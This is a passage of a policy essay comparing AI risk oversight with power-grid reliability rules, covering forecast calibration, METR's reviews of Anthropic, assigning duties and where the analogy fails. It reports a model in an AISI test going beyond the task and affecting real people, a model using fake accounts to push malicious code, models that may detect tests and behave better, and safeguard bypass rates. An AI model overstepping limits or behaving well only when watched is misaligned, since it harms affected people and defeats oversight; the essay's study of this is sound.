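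A developer could make smaller, testable predictions. Before releasing a model, it could forecast how often the model will cheat in a new set of tests, how many serious incidents its monitors will find in three months, or what share of attacks will get past its filters. An independent body could publish scores for the accuracy of these forecasts. Over a few dozen predictions, the scores would show whether the developer tends to be overconfident. Consistent overconfidence about ordinary failures would be a reason to distrust its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe, though good scores would not validate that estimate.

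Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had more access but could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot reproduce its reasoning as companies in California can reproduce a reserve requirement.

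Anthropic has also offered METR wider access than the October review had. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators like these to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

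In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection about authority is the strongest. California's monitor is a department of the grid operator it reviews, and it could not force the operator to abandon its forecasting method either. But federal rules require the operator to have a monitor, so the operator cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding. Illinois's audit requirement will give outside checks of AI developers some legal basis from 2028. Until then, voluntary reviews can still change what companies publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not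 adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Reviews that apply a common method to several developers would be even more useful, because readers could at least ask why one company's risk looks higher than another's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers from inside the company.

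### Naming who must act

NERC's standards name the type of organisation that must meet each requirement. AI incidents often involve several organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one in which AISI asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

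Anthropic trained the model, while AISI designed and ran the test. A rule that assigned specific duties would be better than one that required only "adequate precautions", which would let each blame the other. The developer would be responsible for disclosing known behaviour, the tester for isolating and monitoring the test, and whoever controls the model for stopping it. The customer who deploys an agent could have a separate duty to limit its access to money, passwords and equipment.

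After the 2019 blackout, Britain's regulator could not fine small generators that had no licence. SB 53 places its main duties on large developers, which could leave a similar gap in enforcement for smaller companies that adapt those developers' models or connect them to other software. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that risk thresholds for developers are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and nobody further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

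### Where the comparison breaks down

Power stations last for decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, so the old model's failure record may be a poor guide to the new one. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Developers could treat each release as a new plant that has to qualify again. This is practical for common failures, because 30,000 trials can fit into a few weeks. A developer can also release the model to a small share of customers first and expand only if the measured failure rate stays within the limit. Neither method gives a developer enough time to gather evidence about a failure that occurs once in a billion tasks.

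Copies of a model also share its faults. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day and fail independently, about ten will fail, usually between about seven and 13. If they fail only together, because of a shared flaw, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will fail that day. Grid operators reduce this risk by limiting how much they depend on a single unit, and a bank or hospital could similarly limit the share of critical work done by one model. Using several models would help less if developers trained them on similar data or protected them with the same filter.

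Test results may not predict how an AI model behaves in use because, unlike a turbine, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected the tests. If models behave well only when they detect a test, running more trials would make developers more confident in a wrong estimate.

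Measuring an AI system's performance on real work is the best available approach, and the grid's performance limits are also based on operating data. But real tasks often lack a known correct answer, and some failures become visible only after they cause harm. Developers therefore need data from both tests and real work, and a large gap between the two should be enough to trigger an investigation.

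Attackers also pose a problem that weather does not, because they look for ways around a limit. Gray Swan estimates that an attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. If someone made 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from each failure or the developer may close the account. A limit on misuse should therefore cover what a determined attacker can achieve in a day or a week, and testers need to keep inventing new attacks.

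AI developers have no single quantity to measure and keep in balance, as grid operators do with frequency, so one score could not replace separate limits on cheating, unauthorised access and help with weapons. Each would need its own definition and record. Grid operators also need more than one measure, because frequency does not show whether a line is overloaded or whether there will be a shortage of power stations in five years.
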